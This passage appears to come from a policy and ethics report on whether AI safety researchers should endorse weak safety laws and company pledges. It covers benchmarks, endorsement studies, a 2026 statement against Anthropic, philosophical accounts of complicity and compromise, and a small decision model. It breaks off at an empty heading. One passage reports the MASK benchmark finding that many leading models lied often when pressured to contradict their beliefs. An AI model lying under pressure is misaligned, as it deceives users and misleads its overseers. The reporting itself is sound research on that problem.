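Small choices in a measure's design made a large difference to how closely it followed capability. Researchers often want to know whether a model is *calibrated*, meaning that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure, also improves when a model is right more often, and it followed capability closely, while a measure that isolates calibration did not.

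Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. In 2025, some of the same researchers published *The MASK Benchmark*, which separates honesty from accuracy. They asked a model a neutral question to find out what it believed, then pressured it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and many leading models lied often. A company that relied on TruthfulQA could still have reported steady progress on honesty.

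A high correlation between a safety benchmark and general capabilities suggests that the problem it measures may shrink as models improve, without special safety research. The benchmark can still be useful, and the people using it can be honest. Models that repeat fewer misconceptions, for example, are better for users whatever the cause. A benchmark with a low correlation may still fail to capture anything dangerous.

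The method tests research claims, and nobody has an equivalent for endorsements. A statistician can check what a benchmark tracks because it gives scores for dozens of models, but a professor's seat on a company's advisory board produces no scores to analyze. Researchers have to measure what the professor's name adds by showing it to some people and not to others.

### What endorsements do to public opinion

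Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment of this kind on climate change with 10,527 people in 27 countries. Some participants read that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. This improved their estimates of the scientific consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, but changed their own beliefs and worry by only 0.05 to 0.10. It had no direct effect on their support for public action.

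That modestly supports the view that an endorsement gives the public little false assurance. But most people had heard about climate change for years, while few voters have a firm opinion on whether a federal audit regime would contain a dangerous model. An expert's endorsement could well sway people more when they know so little about the subject.

In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested whether scientists damage their own credibility by taking sides. They showed 1,235 Americans one of six versions of a social media post by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a report of a research finding to a demand for a particular policy. People found the scientist about equally credible in five of the versions, including one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. His credibility suffered only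 when he called for more nuclear power plants. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ between versions.

This is reassuring for researchers who fear losing their reputation if they testify for or against a bill. It also suggests that the content of a policy affects their reputation more than the act of advocating does, although one unpopular proposal is not enough to show what makes supporting a policy damaging.

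Support for a politician carries a larger risk. The science journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. The following year, Floyd Zhang told a random part of a sample of more than 4,000 Americans about the endorsement. *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19*, which Zhang published in 2023, reports that Trump supporters who learned of it trusted *Nature* much less and scientists in general somewhat less. When Zhang offered them the journal's articles on vaccines, which they might have needed, they were over a third less likely to ask for them. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's view of either candidate.

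AI bills have so far been less partisan than presidential candidates, but a researcher who endorses one party's bill in an election year is still closer to *Nature*'s situation than to that of Kotcher's fictional scientist. Having a sponsor from each party would reduce the danger.

AI experts may also have less trust to lend than other scientists. A 2025 survey study in *PNAS Nexus* found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, largely because they doubted that AI scientists were careful about unintended consequences. Liberals and conservatives differed less in their views of AI scientists than in their views of climate scientists. If people distrust AI scientists mainly for seeming careless, a researcher who says "this measure isn't enough" might gain credibility. Nobody appears to have tested that directly.

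Coxon's resignation shows how many people one expert's statement can reach. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, reported that Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic got 159 million views. Days earlier, Newton had explained why the public discounts such warnings from AI companies: people can suspect the companies of marketing themselves or trying to shape regulation in their own favour. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe a surge in public attention to AI risk after the resignation. They add that the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the surge was due to Coxon.

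### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a large group of experts tried to take away the company's reputation for safety. *The MisAnthropic Statement* concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also say the company uses "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation".

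The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, gave more detail on the charges. It said that Anthropic was presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, had in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*).

The evidence for these charges is uneven. Anthropic did drop its general promise to pause, but "quietly" is a poor description, because it published the new policy and the person who led the rewrite publicly defended it at length. The lobbying charge has better support, from Anthropic's leaked draft bill and the changes it sought to SB 1047. CAIS's advocacy arm had co-sponsored SB 1047, so CAIS was not neutral about it. The statement leaves out Anthropic's unconditional endorsement of SB 53.

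#### Who signed

The site listed about 90 names at launch, including safety researchers such as Geoffrey Irving and Stephen Casper, and campaigners for a halt such as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. George Hotz also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Other signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the psychologist Steven Pinker, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the novelists Joanne Harris and Chuck Wendig, a former prime minister of Nepal, and Metzinger, who had complained of ethics-washing seven years earlier.

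Such a mixed group is hard to dismiss as a faction, which may help it avoid the kind of backlash that *Nature* faced. Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS, told reporters that the signatories "disagree on almost everything". But they could hardly have agreed on a remedy, since Soares and Verdon want opposite things from AI policy. The signatories ask readers to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to gain power but name no law or safeguard that would satisfy them, which leaves legislators without guidance on how to vote.

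The people named also differ in what they can vouch for. A Fields Medal does not qualify anyone to judge a company's safeguards. Checking some of the charges takes no special expertise, though, since anybody can compare two versions of a published policy.

Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 signatures by the evening of 19 November, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, reported more than 1,000 on 24 November. Anyone could sign through a form on the site, so the total measures support more than expertise. Hiscott and Hendrycks, writing in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), say that CAIS led the statement. CAIS's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), instead says that it "joined a rare coalition", which makes the coalition sound more spontaneous than it was.

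Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion, a record for an initial public offering. This is weak evidence that the statement failed, because most large investors had probably already decided whether to buy by the time the organisers published it. Any effects on recruitment or legislators' trust would take longer to appear.

#### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic had defended its safety record in September, when Coxon resigned. A spokesperson told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its responsible scaling policy. That defence would not satisfy the signatories, who cite the weakening of that policy as evidence against the company.

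A more general objection is that critics should concentrate on companies that do less about safety. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US and signed the statement, hears this often. She answers in *Anthropic delenda est* that Anthropic does the same harm as its competitors, and does further harm by spreading the idea that superintelligence can be built safely as long as Anthropic builds it. The statement's introduction gives a similar reason for focusing on Anthropic, saying that the company "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". That is an exaggeration, since OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever named his next company Safe Superintelligence.

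Elmore's answer does not address another part of the objection, which is that if experts are hardest on the company that publishes most about its risks, other companies may decide to publish less. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has already warned investors that its position on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action." But the objection would also protect any company that talked more candidly than its competitors, however little it did. Critics could reduce the problem by giving credit for particular disclosures and criticizing only what the company does.

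It is hard to tell what safety researchers who did not sign the statement thought of it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were not among the names listed at launch, which could mean that they disagreed, wanted different wording or had not been asked. Silence is even harder to interpret because Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who were early investors in Anthropic, are also among the largest donors to AI safety work. An organisation that depends on either of them might keep quiet whatever it thought. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the wider split between the company and the safety movement as "acrimonious".

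### Signs of honest partial work

A weak measure can be a sincere first step, and readers can look for some evidence of sincerity even if they can't see anyone's motives. One sign is that its promoters say what it doesn't do where most readers will look. Admitting in a press release that "this law does nothing about loss of control" is better evidence than admitting it on page 40 of a technical report. Specific terms are another sign, because they are harder to reinterpret. A company that promises "safety" can later say it meant polite chatbots, which is harder if it promised to prevent human extinction.

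A company's openness about the dangers of AI is limited evidence that it will act on them, because it can easily admit a danger and still carry on as planned. Anthropic has been unusually open about these dangers, and the signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement treat its warnings as part of the branding.

Outside checks are harder to fake if the checker can publish an unwelcome result and does not depend on the company for its next contract. *Beware safety-washing* recommends standards and independent certification, like the labels that certify humane farming, but notes that companies may learn to game them. Some researchers tried something similar for academic papers, a questionnaire on how the work reduces the risk of catastrophe. Critics expected authors to treat it as a formality. Supporters replied that even a bad answer gives others a more definite claim to attack than vague talk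 about safety does.

The best evidence of a company's motives is probably a commitment that has already cost it something. Economists explain why with models of *signalling*, in which people learn about someone's hidden motives from what that person is willing to pay for. Suppose a safety measure costs a company C and improves its reputation by an amount worth B. A company that doesn't care about safety will adopt the measure if B is greater than C. A company that does care also values the added safety, at V, so it will adopt it if B + V is greater than C. Adoption therefore shows which kind of company it is only when C is between B and B + V.

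If the reputation is worth $10 million and the sincere company values the safety at $30 million, a programme that costs $5 million doesn't show which company is sincere, because both would pay for it. Only the sincere company would pay for one that costs $20 million. The hotel cards fail this test because they saved the hotels money.

By this standard, Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause was weak evidence of sincerity, because the company never had to give anything up for it. The ASL-3 safeguards are better evidence, since many departments had to work on them and the company turned them on before it had proof that the risk was high. Even so, to be convincing, safeguards have to cost a lot compared with what a reputation for safety is worth, and for the biggest companies that reputation could be worth a great deal. If it added just 1% to Anthropic's initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, it would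 be worth $15 billion, and a company indifferent to safety could profitably spend a large part of that on real safeguards.

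## Honesty, complicity and compromise

A researcher can expect an endorsement to do some good and still think it would be wrong to give it. Endorsing a weak measure might mean lying about what one wants. It might also make the researcher partly to blame for harm a company later does, or betray principles on which the researcher has built a career. Philosophers have long studied the last two worries, while the first set off an angry argument within AI safety.

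### Whether backing second best is lying

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023) describe reasoning they kept hearing when they talked to people about pausing AI development. These people said that stopping work on artificial general intelligence would be great but is infeasible, so one should push for something feasible. They thought anyone who also called for a halt would sound extreme and lose influence, so it was better to avoid the subject without saying anything false.

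They call this lying, which they define as hiding a belief in a way that predictably leads others to believe false things, whatever the intent. They also thought it did practical harm. When they argued for a halt, people often told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed. They blamed this on researchers who loudly praised responsible scaling policies but kept quiet about wanting a halt, which made it harder for anyone else to ask for one.

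The most popular reply compared AI policy to the minimum wage. Someone who wants $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, and this isn't dishonest unless they hide their preference for $20 elsewhere. Similarly, a researcher could believe that a perfect society would pause AI development and still think an RSP is worth supporting in our society.

The reply defends people who support a second-best policy, but not people who conceal their first choice. Its writer even accepted that this concealment is misleading and arguably dishonest, and mainly objected to calling it "lying". Huppert and Levine, whose work Chicago Booth describes, define dishonesty as communication that fosters false beliefs in others, which covers misleading and dodging as well as lying.

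The wage comparison also has a weakness. Everyone can see that $15 is less than $20, and most people would guess that a campaigner for $15 might like more. But a voter who hears a researcher praise an RSP can't tell whether the researcher thinks it is three quarters of what is needed or a hundredth. So the researcher has to say more than the wage campaigner to avoid misleading people.

People also expect different things from a scientist than from a negotiator. According to the University of Maryland's *Nick in Political Philosophy* (2026), Nathan Howard and Nick Laskowski argue that honesty means "pursuing an activity according to rules you're entrusted to follow". A union official bargaining over wages may keep quiet about the lowest offer the union would take, because both sides know how bargaining works, but a legislator who calls an expert witness expects to hear the expert's full judgement.

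One commenter on Leahy and Alfour's essay gave a good example from a US Senate hearing in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but then asked about jobs, and Altman talked about jobs. Another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. When a senator asked again, Altman said it was that "we cause significant harm to the world". That was probably true, but a senator who knew nothing else about Altman's views could not have guessed that he meant extinction.

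Other readers doubted that the people accused of hiding a belief actually held it. Leahy and Alfour wanted leading organisations to announce that AI progress should stop, and that there was more than a 10% chance of everyone dying if it didn't. One reader asked whether most people at those organisations believed this, and worried that critics would treat real disagreement as dishonesty.

Paul Christiano's case shows that the worry was reasonable. Leahy and Alfour called his silence the loudest of all. On the day the essay appeared on the forum, Christiano published his endorsement of RSPs, including his view that a global pause would reduce risk further. His stated first preference was more complicated than "stop", though. He also thought that a pause in the West alone, with no limit on new computing hardware, might not reduce risk, because developers could later catch up quickly or work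 in countries with laxer rules.

In *On Lies and Liars*, a reply to critics, Alfour defined lying as giving people "anti-information", which predictably makes them more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. He conceded that some lies are justified, such as lying to a murderer who asks where your friend is, and that people can lie by accident. He still thought honesty should be a very strong default, because believing you can do better by breaking the rule is much easier than actually doing better.

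The definition is too broad because it counts accidents as lies, but it draws attention to misunderstandings that an endorser can foresee. A researcher who knows that a press release will quote "a vital step" and drop "though nowhere near enough" can't fairly blame readers for missing the caveat.

After this exchange, researchers still have a duty to state their first preference, but no duty to reject their second. The researcher whom a state legislator asked for a sentence about her disclosure bill could write, "I would prefer a law that can stop dangerous systems, and I support this one because it makes companies report accidents." If her office cuts the first half, he can publish the whole sentence himself or withdraw the quotation. He doesn't have to repeat his preference in every conversation, but he should state it somewhere legislators and journalists will find it, and answer truthfully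 if they ask. If he is unsure whether a halt would be good, he should say that instead.

Researchers who say openly that they want a halt to AI development may lose influence. A commenter who works in animal advocacy thought that no social movement would have got anywhere if its members had always demanded their ideal outcome. That is a good reason not to demand a halt at every meeting, but it doesn't justify researchers letting people think they have never wanted one.

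### Contributing to a wrong or only standing near it

An honest endorser can still share the blame for what others do. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin define people as complicit if they voluntarily contribute to another person's wrongdoing. They must also know, or be at fault for not knowing, that they are contributing and that the other person is acting wrongly. They don't have to share the wrongdoer's aims. Someone who meets these conditions needs to justify their contribution, and may be able to do so.

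Merely associating with a wrongdoer is different. It might mean socialising with them, overlooking what they do or forgiving them later. In a 2017 summary of the book, Lepora and Goodin count such involvement as less than complicity until it affects the wrong. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online guide, gives the example of criminals who commit another crime because they know a witness won't report them.

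A contribution to a wrong can count even if it turns out to make no difference. Suppose four marksmen in a firing squad hit the victim's heart at the same moment. No single shot was necessary, but any of them might have been, because the other guns could have jammed. Lepora and Goodin therefore judge contributions by what people could expect beforehand, and call a contribution more *central* if it is necessary in a larger share of the ways the wrong could happen, weighted by their probability. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of misleading regulators about its safeguards, and 5 of those 50 percentage points depend on a certain professor vouching for it. The professor's centrality is 5/50, or 0.1.

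They also ask how many chance events and choices lie between the contribution and the harm, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the contributor helped make the plan or only followed it. The online guide gives their formula for blame, which can be written as *R* × (*B* × *C* + *S*). *R* is how responsible the contributor is, *B* is how bad the wrong is, *C* is the size of the contribution, and *S* is how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint bears no blame because *R* is zero. If an adviser dislikes a company's plans, *S* is zero, but the adviser can still bear a good deal of blame.

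Applying this to AI requires identifying the wrong in which a researcher might be complicit. A legislator who writes a weak disclosure law isn't wronging anybody, so a researcher who signs a letter supporting it usually isn't complicit in anything. The case for complicity is stronger if the measure takes away protections that people already have, as the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws would have done. There is also a case if a company is building something recklessly and uses a weak policy to reassure officials.

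#### A signature, a board seat and a job

Endorsing a weak but additive law is therefore rarely complicity. Signing a letter in support of the moratorium would have been a contribution, though seldom a central one, and Congress still had to vote. Signatories can withdraw their names later, but many people who read the original headline won't hear about it.

If a company ignores its advisory board and never mentions it, a board member is merely associated with the company and contributes almost nothing to what it does. The member contributes more once the company cites the board to recruit staff or calm a regulator, and a member who knows about this needs to justify staying. A member who learns that the company has broken a safety promise also needs to justify saying nothing, if the company is relying on that silence. Members who help write the safety policy share responsibility for its content,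 but this doesn't make them planners of the model's development.

A job usually involves the largest contribution. An engineer who trains a frontier model contributes directly to building it and is clearly complicit if building it is wrong. It is harder to say whether a safety researcher at the same company is complicit. Finding a flaw that delays a release works against the wrong, while making a model follow instructions better may make it both safer and easier to sell. An employee's contribution can be less central if the company could hire somebody else, but the employee, like the marksman, still contributes.

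Lepora and Goodin's account has at least one gap. A man who watches a colleague being harassed and says nothing seems complicit even if speaking up would have changed nothing. If that is right, a researcher who privately thinks a safety claim is false and says nothing may be complicit even if the silence has no effect. To call the researcher complicit, Lepora and Goodin would have to show that the silence might have contributed to the wrong. Often it might have, since companies can point to a lack of criticism.

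A researcher who would be complicit in a weak measure by endorsing it may still be right to do so. Lepora and Goodin write that complicity "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation", a line quoted in the review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*. The reviewer expects some readers to find this too concerned with consequences. But Lepora and Goodin insist that good intentions don't cancel the wrong. A board member who stays because she can prevent something worse should admit that her name also helps the company, and keep checking that staying is worthwhile.

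### George and the keener rival

Bernard Williams thought that weighing outcomes leaves something out. In *Against Utilitarianism*, part of his contribution to a book with J. J. C. Smart, he imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. George is in poor health and can't find work. His wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man answers that the laboratory will exist anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone likely to pursue the research with more zeal.

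Utilitarians judge actions by how much good they produce overall. Williams thought they would find it obvious that George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams said many of us would wonder whether that could be right. He thought utilitarianism excludes the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. By that idea, if George refuses, the keener chemist is responsible for their own work.

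Williams connected this with *integrity*, by which he meant more than being honest or hard to bribe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of his work as an attempt to keep moral theory from alienating people from the projects and commitments that make them who they are. George's opposition to chemical weapons is one of these commitments, not just a preference to be added to everyone else's.

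The obvious objection is that George is being squeamish, and that his children and the victims of the weapons will suffer so that he can keep a clean conscience. Williams answered that this charge adds no new fact about the situation. It assumes the utilitarian view that George's feelings are discomforts that should count for little, and he has no reason to see them that way unless he already accepts utilitarianism. Williams seems right about the logic of the charge. But somebody who isn't a utilitarian can still think that enough victims would outweigh George's commitments, and Williams's example doesn't show how many that would take.

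AI company staff sometimes make the older chemist's argument about their own jobs. The comparison is close for someone who thinks nobody should be building frontier models and is offered a job training one. It is weaker for someone asked to endorse a law, because supporting an incident-reporting bill doesn't require anyone to do what they oppose. And for many safety researchers, the central commitment is preventing a catastrophe. If taking a job would help do that, refusing it might betray their values more than accepting it would.

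Endorsements also differ from George's case because they are public. Williams considered whether George's choice might set a bad precedent, and concluded that George wasn't in a public enough position for the question to arise. A well-known safety researcher who joins an AI company or appears in its advertisements is in such a position. Younger researchers, including some who will do much less good there, may decide from this example that working at the company is acceptable.

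### Conviction, responsibility and the scholar's job

In *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture published in 1919, the German sociologist Max Weber described the conflict as one between two ethics. People who follow the first, translated as an "ethic of ultimate ends" but which scholars now usually call an *ethic of conviction*, do what they believe is right and don't hold themselves responsible for the results. Weber's example is a revolutionary trade unionist who would be unmoved if shown that his action will strengthen his opponents and increase the oppression of his class. People who follow the second, an *ethic of responsibility*, answer for the foreseeable results of their actions, including those that depend on other people's ordinary failings.

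Researchers can refuse or endorse a bill from either conviction or responsibility, in Weber's sense. A researcher who rejects a useful bill because it isn't a ban, and doesn't care whether any law passes, is like the trade unionist. So is one who endorses a weak bill and then blames the public for thinking it solved the problem. The endorser is responsible for that misunderstanding if it was foreseeable.

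Weber also doubted that complete truthfulness always serves the truth. After the First World War, some Germans blamed their own country for it and published documents in support. He thought this one-sided publication only stirred up passions, and that a methodical, nonpartisan inquiry would have taught everyone more. His example is a fair warning against releasing damaging facts without context. But it doesn't count against the duty to state a first preference, because a researcher who supports a bill and also says what it leaves out is giving more context.

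Max Weber guessed that nine in ten people who boasted of their convictions were windbags. Yet he was moved by the mature person who feels responsible for the consequences and at some point says, "Here I stand; I can do no other." He gave no rule for when that point comes. He thought a person with a true vocation for politics needs both an ethic of conviction and an ethic of responsibility, but said that nobody can prescribe which one another person should follow.

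Max Weber's most relevant remark for researchers may be in a 1920 letter explaining why he was leaving the national committee of the German Democratic Party. He wrote that a politician has to make compromises, but that he himself was a scholar. Beetham (1974), in *Max Weber and the Theory of Modern Politics*, translates the next part as "The scholar may not compromise". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has "the scholar may not cover them", where "them" means the politicians' compromises, and this is closer to the German it prints. A researcher following Beetham's version could hardly support any partial measure, whereas the Encyclopedia's version allows supporting a compromise but not helping politicians disguise it as a complete solution.

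Crooked Timber's *Worst Colleague Ever* (2020) reads the letter less favorably, as a fancy way for Weber to say that nobody ever did anything right. An expert who has found no proposal worth supporting in five years might consider whether the same criticism applies to them.

### Margalit's rotten compromises

In *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace*, the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit (2006) looks for compromises that people should reject "come what may". He calls these *rotten* and defines them narrowly, as agreements that establish or maintain a political order with systematic cruelty and humiliation as permanent features. By humiliation he means treating human beings as if they weren't human. He singles this out because he thinks morality rests on our shared humanity, so a regime that denies it attacks morality itself.

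Margalit's main example is slavery in the American constitution, which barred Congress from banning the import of slaves until 1808 and required states to return people who had escaped. The framers hadn't created slavery, and some could have believed that a union would end it sooner. Margalit accepts that this matters, but he asks how long the victims would have to wait. He suggests a limit of one generation, because nobody may sacrifice the whole lives of people now living for the sake of those who come later. He calls this the *desert generation* test, after the Israelites who died in the wilderness before their children reached the Promised Land. Twenty years of further imports came close to the limit, and even then the constitution promised no end to slavery. In a later talk, *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2009), Margalit compared the concession to a cockroach in soup and concluded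 that it ruined the agreement.

An agreement can also be rotten because of who signs it. Margalit thinks the Munich agreement of 1938, which gave part of Czechoslovakia to Germany, might have been defensible if Germany had had a democratic government, but was rotten because Hitler stood for the destruction of morality. He considers trusting a man who kept breaking his word an error of political judgement and "not a moral sin". Researchers who endorsed Anthropic's 2023 policy, and then saw the company drop its general promise to pause, may also have judged badly, but on Margalit's account that alone would not make their endorsement morally rotten.

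Margalit admits that "come what may" is an overstatement. He thinks people should accept a rotten compromise if, and only if, it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. A reviewer in Commonweal finds the rule ambiguous in another way, because inhuman regimes differ in how bad they are, and Margalit is more willing to accept compromises with Stalin's regime than with Hitler's.

### AI measures to refuse whatever the consequences

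None of the AI laws, bills and company promises that researchers have argued about since 2023 is rotten in Margalit's sense. Disclosure laws, voluntary accords and policies with escape clauses don't set up cruel regimes. The 2025 moratorium was worse. Margalit might not have called it a compromise, because it required nothing of AI companies and he thinks a real compromise needs concessions from both sides. But it would still have belonged with the "shabby, shoddy" deals that he thinks are bad, but not bad enough to refuse no matter what. The good reasons to oppose it depended on its consequences.

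Suppose several governments agreed to limit the training of frontier models, but one joined only because the others promised to supply AI surveillance for camps where it held an ethnic minority. The treaty might reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but it would meet Margalit's test because it would also help maintain a regime of cruelty and humiliation. A promise to close the camps in forty years would fail the desert generation test. Margalit would tell an expert to refuse to endorse the treaty unless it prevented much worse cruelty and humiliation elsewhere.

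His exception doesn't mention human extinction, which could happen without any cruelty or humiliation in his sense. Read literally, his rule would require people to reject the treaty even if it were the only way to keep everyone alive, including the prisoners. He was writing about war and peace and probably didn't have such a case in mind. It is hard to believe that people should reject the treaty if extinction were otherwise nearly certain, but much easier to believe it if the treaty would only lower the risk from 2% to 1.9%.

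The other authors don't list forbidden measures. Lepora and Goodin always weigh the good an act does against its contribution to the wrong. Williams explains why a person might refuse to do something even though refusing makes things worse, but the refusal depends on that person's commitments, so his argument can't show that all researchers should refuse to endorse the same bill. Weber leaves individuals to decide when to refuse.

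Honesty comes closest to an absolute limit, and it restricts what experts may say about a measure more than which measures they may support. A researcher could support the September 2026 accord because it brings in outside auditors, but should refuse to sign a statement that it makes frontier AI safe if they don't believe that. They should also refuse a seat on a company's advisory board if the contract forbids members to say publicly that the company's safeguards are inadequate. A researcher who expects to find them inadequate could ask the company to remove the clause before deciding whether to join.

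## Comparing endorsement with refusal in numbers

A researcher who can support a measure honestly and without complicity still has to work out whether supporting it would help. That depends on how much good the weak measure would do, and on how an endorsement would change the chances of passing both it and a stronger one. A small model shows how these factors combine. Its inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured them for any AI law.

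### A model with three numbers

Count the value of the strong measure as 1. The model then needs three numbers:

- *s* is the chance that a strong measure eventually passes.
- *w* is the chance that the weak measure passes.
- *v* is the weak measure's value as a share of the strong one's.

Assume that passing one measure doesn't change the other's chances, and that the strong measure replaces the weak one if both pass. There is then a chance *s* of getting the full value of 1. In the remaining cases, which have a probability of 1 − *s*, there is a chance *w* of getting *v*. Each option is therefore worth:

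*s* + (1 − *s*) × *w* × *v*

Suppose endorsing gives *s* = 0.10 and *w* = 0.60, while refusing gives *s* = 0.12 and *w* = 0.50. Refusing raises the strong measure's chances by two percentage points and lowers the weak measure's by ten.

| Value of the weak measure (*v*) | Endorse | Refuse | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.154 | 0.164 | Refuse |
| 0.2 | 0.208 | 0.208 | Tie |
| 0.3 | 0.262 | 0.252 | Endorse |

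With these inputs, the researcher should endorse the measure if it is worth more than a fifth of the strong one.

Few individuals can move a bill's chances by ten points. Suppose that a single signature has a hundredth of these effects, so that refusing raises *s* from 0.10 to 0.1002 and lowers *w* from 0.60 to 0.599. The threshold barely moves, from 0.2 to 0.196, because it depends mostly on the ratio of the two effects rather than their size. Having little influence is therefore not a reason to sign or to refuse, though it does mean that less is at stake. At *v* = 0.3, signing gains about 0.0001 of the strong measure's value.

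A low chance of passage doesn't settle the question either. The 60% in the example is optimistic for Congress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. If endorsing a bill raised its chances only from 4% to 5%, and refusing raised *s* from 10% to 10.2%, the threshold would be 0.22.

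The ratio matters a great deal but is very hard to estimate. In the original example, the threshold would fall to 0.05 if refusing raised *s* by half a percentage point, and would be 0.36 if refusing raised it by four points. Researchers cannot determine from surveys or historical studies which of these is closer for a particular bill. The model is more useful for finding out what two people disagree about. For example, one may think that a disclosure law is nearly worthless, while the other thinks that refusing to back it would change nobody's mind.

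The model also assumes that passing the weak measure does not change *s*, so it leaves out the possibility that the weak measure makes a strong one less likely (crowding out) or more likely (a stepping stone). Suppose instead that a strong measure has a 15% chance of passing if the weak one fails and a 10% chance if it passes. The weak measure is then worth having only if *v* is above about 0.06. If passing the weak measure instead raised the chance from 10% to 15%, it could be worth having even if it were slightly harmful in itself.

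### Three kinds of measure

The simplest case is a state disclosure law with no stronger rival. If refusing to endorse it doesn't raise *s*, the threshold is zero, and a researcher should endorse any such law that does some good. But endorsing can be only slightly better than refusing. With *v* = 0.05, *s* = 0.10 either way, and the same effect on *w* as before, endorsing is worth 0.127 and refusing 0.1225. Refusing would be better if it raised *s* by even half a percentage point. So someone who thinks a law is almost worthless needs to be quite sure that endorsing it won't reassure anyone.

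For a weak federal law that overrides state laws, *v* is the value of the federal rules minus the value of the state laws lost, including laws that states would have passed later. It can be negative, which is why Bullock opposed the Great American AI Act as drafted. Suppose its federal rules were worth 0.15 and the lost state laws 0.25, making *v* −0.10. With the original chances, endorsing is worth 0.046 and refusing 0.076. Refusing is better even if it does not increase *s*, because making the bill less likely to pass is now a benefit.

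The 0.15 would be a guess about how officials behave. Bullock noted that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety, so his department might run the new system badly. Bullock thought the legal powers could still be worth having, in case political attitudes changed later. A researcher could reasonably include that possibility in *v*, but shouldn't also count it as a rise in *s*.

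Companies have usually made an industry-wide voluntary pledge before anyone asks for an endorsement, so *w* is 1 whatever the researcher does. If refusing still raises *s* from 0.10 to 0.12, it beats endorsing at any *v* below 1. But in the experiments on company promises, the promise itself caused the crowding out, and an expert's approval may add little to it. Endorsing could instead raise *s*, if it helped persuade legislators to make the pledge compulsory. It could also affect *w*, if public praise made the companies more likely to keep their word.

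Conditional support can do better than either endorsing or refusing. Suppose a researcher backs the bill while saying what it leaves out, and this keeps three quarters of the benefit of endorsing and three quarters of the benefit of refusing, so that *s* = 0.115 and *w* = 0.575. At *v* = 0.2, conditional support is then worth 0.217, while endorsing and refusing are each worth 0.208. If it kept only half of each benefit, it would be no better than endorsing or refusing. The carbon tax experiments give some reason to expect more than half, since telling people how little the nudge would do didn't reduce their support for the nudge.

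### When a threat to withhold support is credible

The analysis so far assumes the measure's text is fixed. But a sponsor who wants an endorsement can improve the measure to get it, which is probably the best argument for refusing to endorse a measure that is worth having.

Suppose *v* is 0.3, so endorsing beats refusing by 0.01. The researcher refuses anyway and names an amendment that would raise *v* to 0.5. If the sponsor accepts, the researcher endorses the amended bill, which is worth 0.37. Refusing is then the better choice if the chance that the sponsor accepts is above about 8.5%, assuming the amendment doesn't make the bill harder to pass.

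But the sponsor has to believe that the researcher will hold out. Political scientists have studied this problem mostly through presidential vetoes. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) reviews models in which Congress makes an offer and the president accepts or rejects it. Each side has a favourite policy and likes other policies less the further they are from it. If Congress knows that the president wants a bigger change than it does, it passes its own favourite bill. The president signs because the bill is still better than no change.

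Everyone can see that a researcher who finds an additive law too weak still prefers it to no law, so a threat to refuse endorsement has little effect. Repeating the refusal doesn't help. Cameron and McCarty describe work by David Primo, who found that when the president and Congress know each other's preferences, Congress makes the same offer however many rounds of bargaining there are. In the final round, the president will accept anything at least as good as the status quo. Both sides know this, so the president gains nothing by holding out in the round before.

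#### Bluffing and reputation

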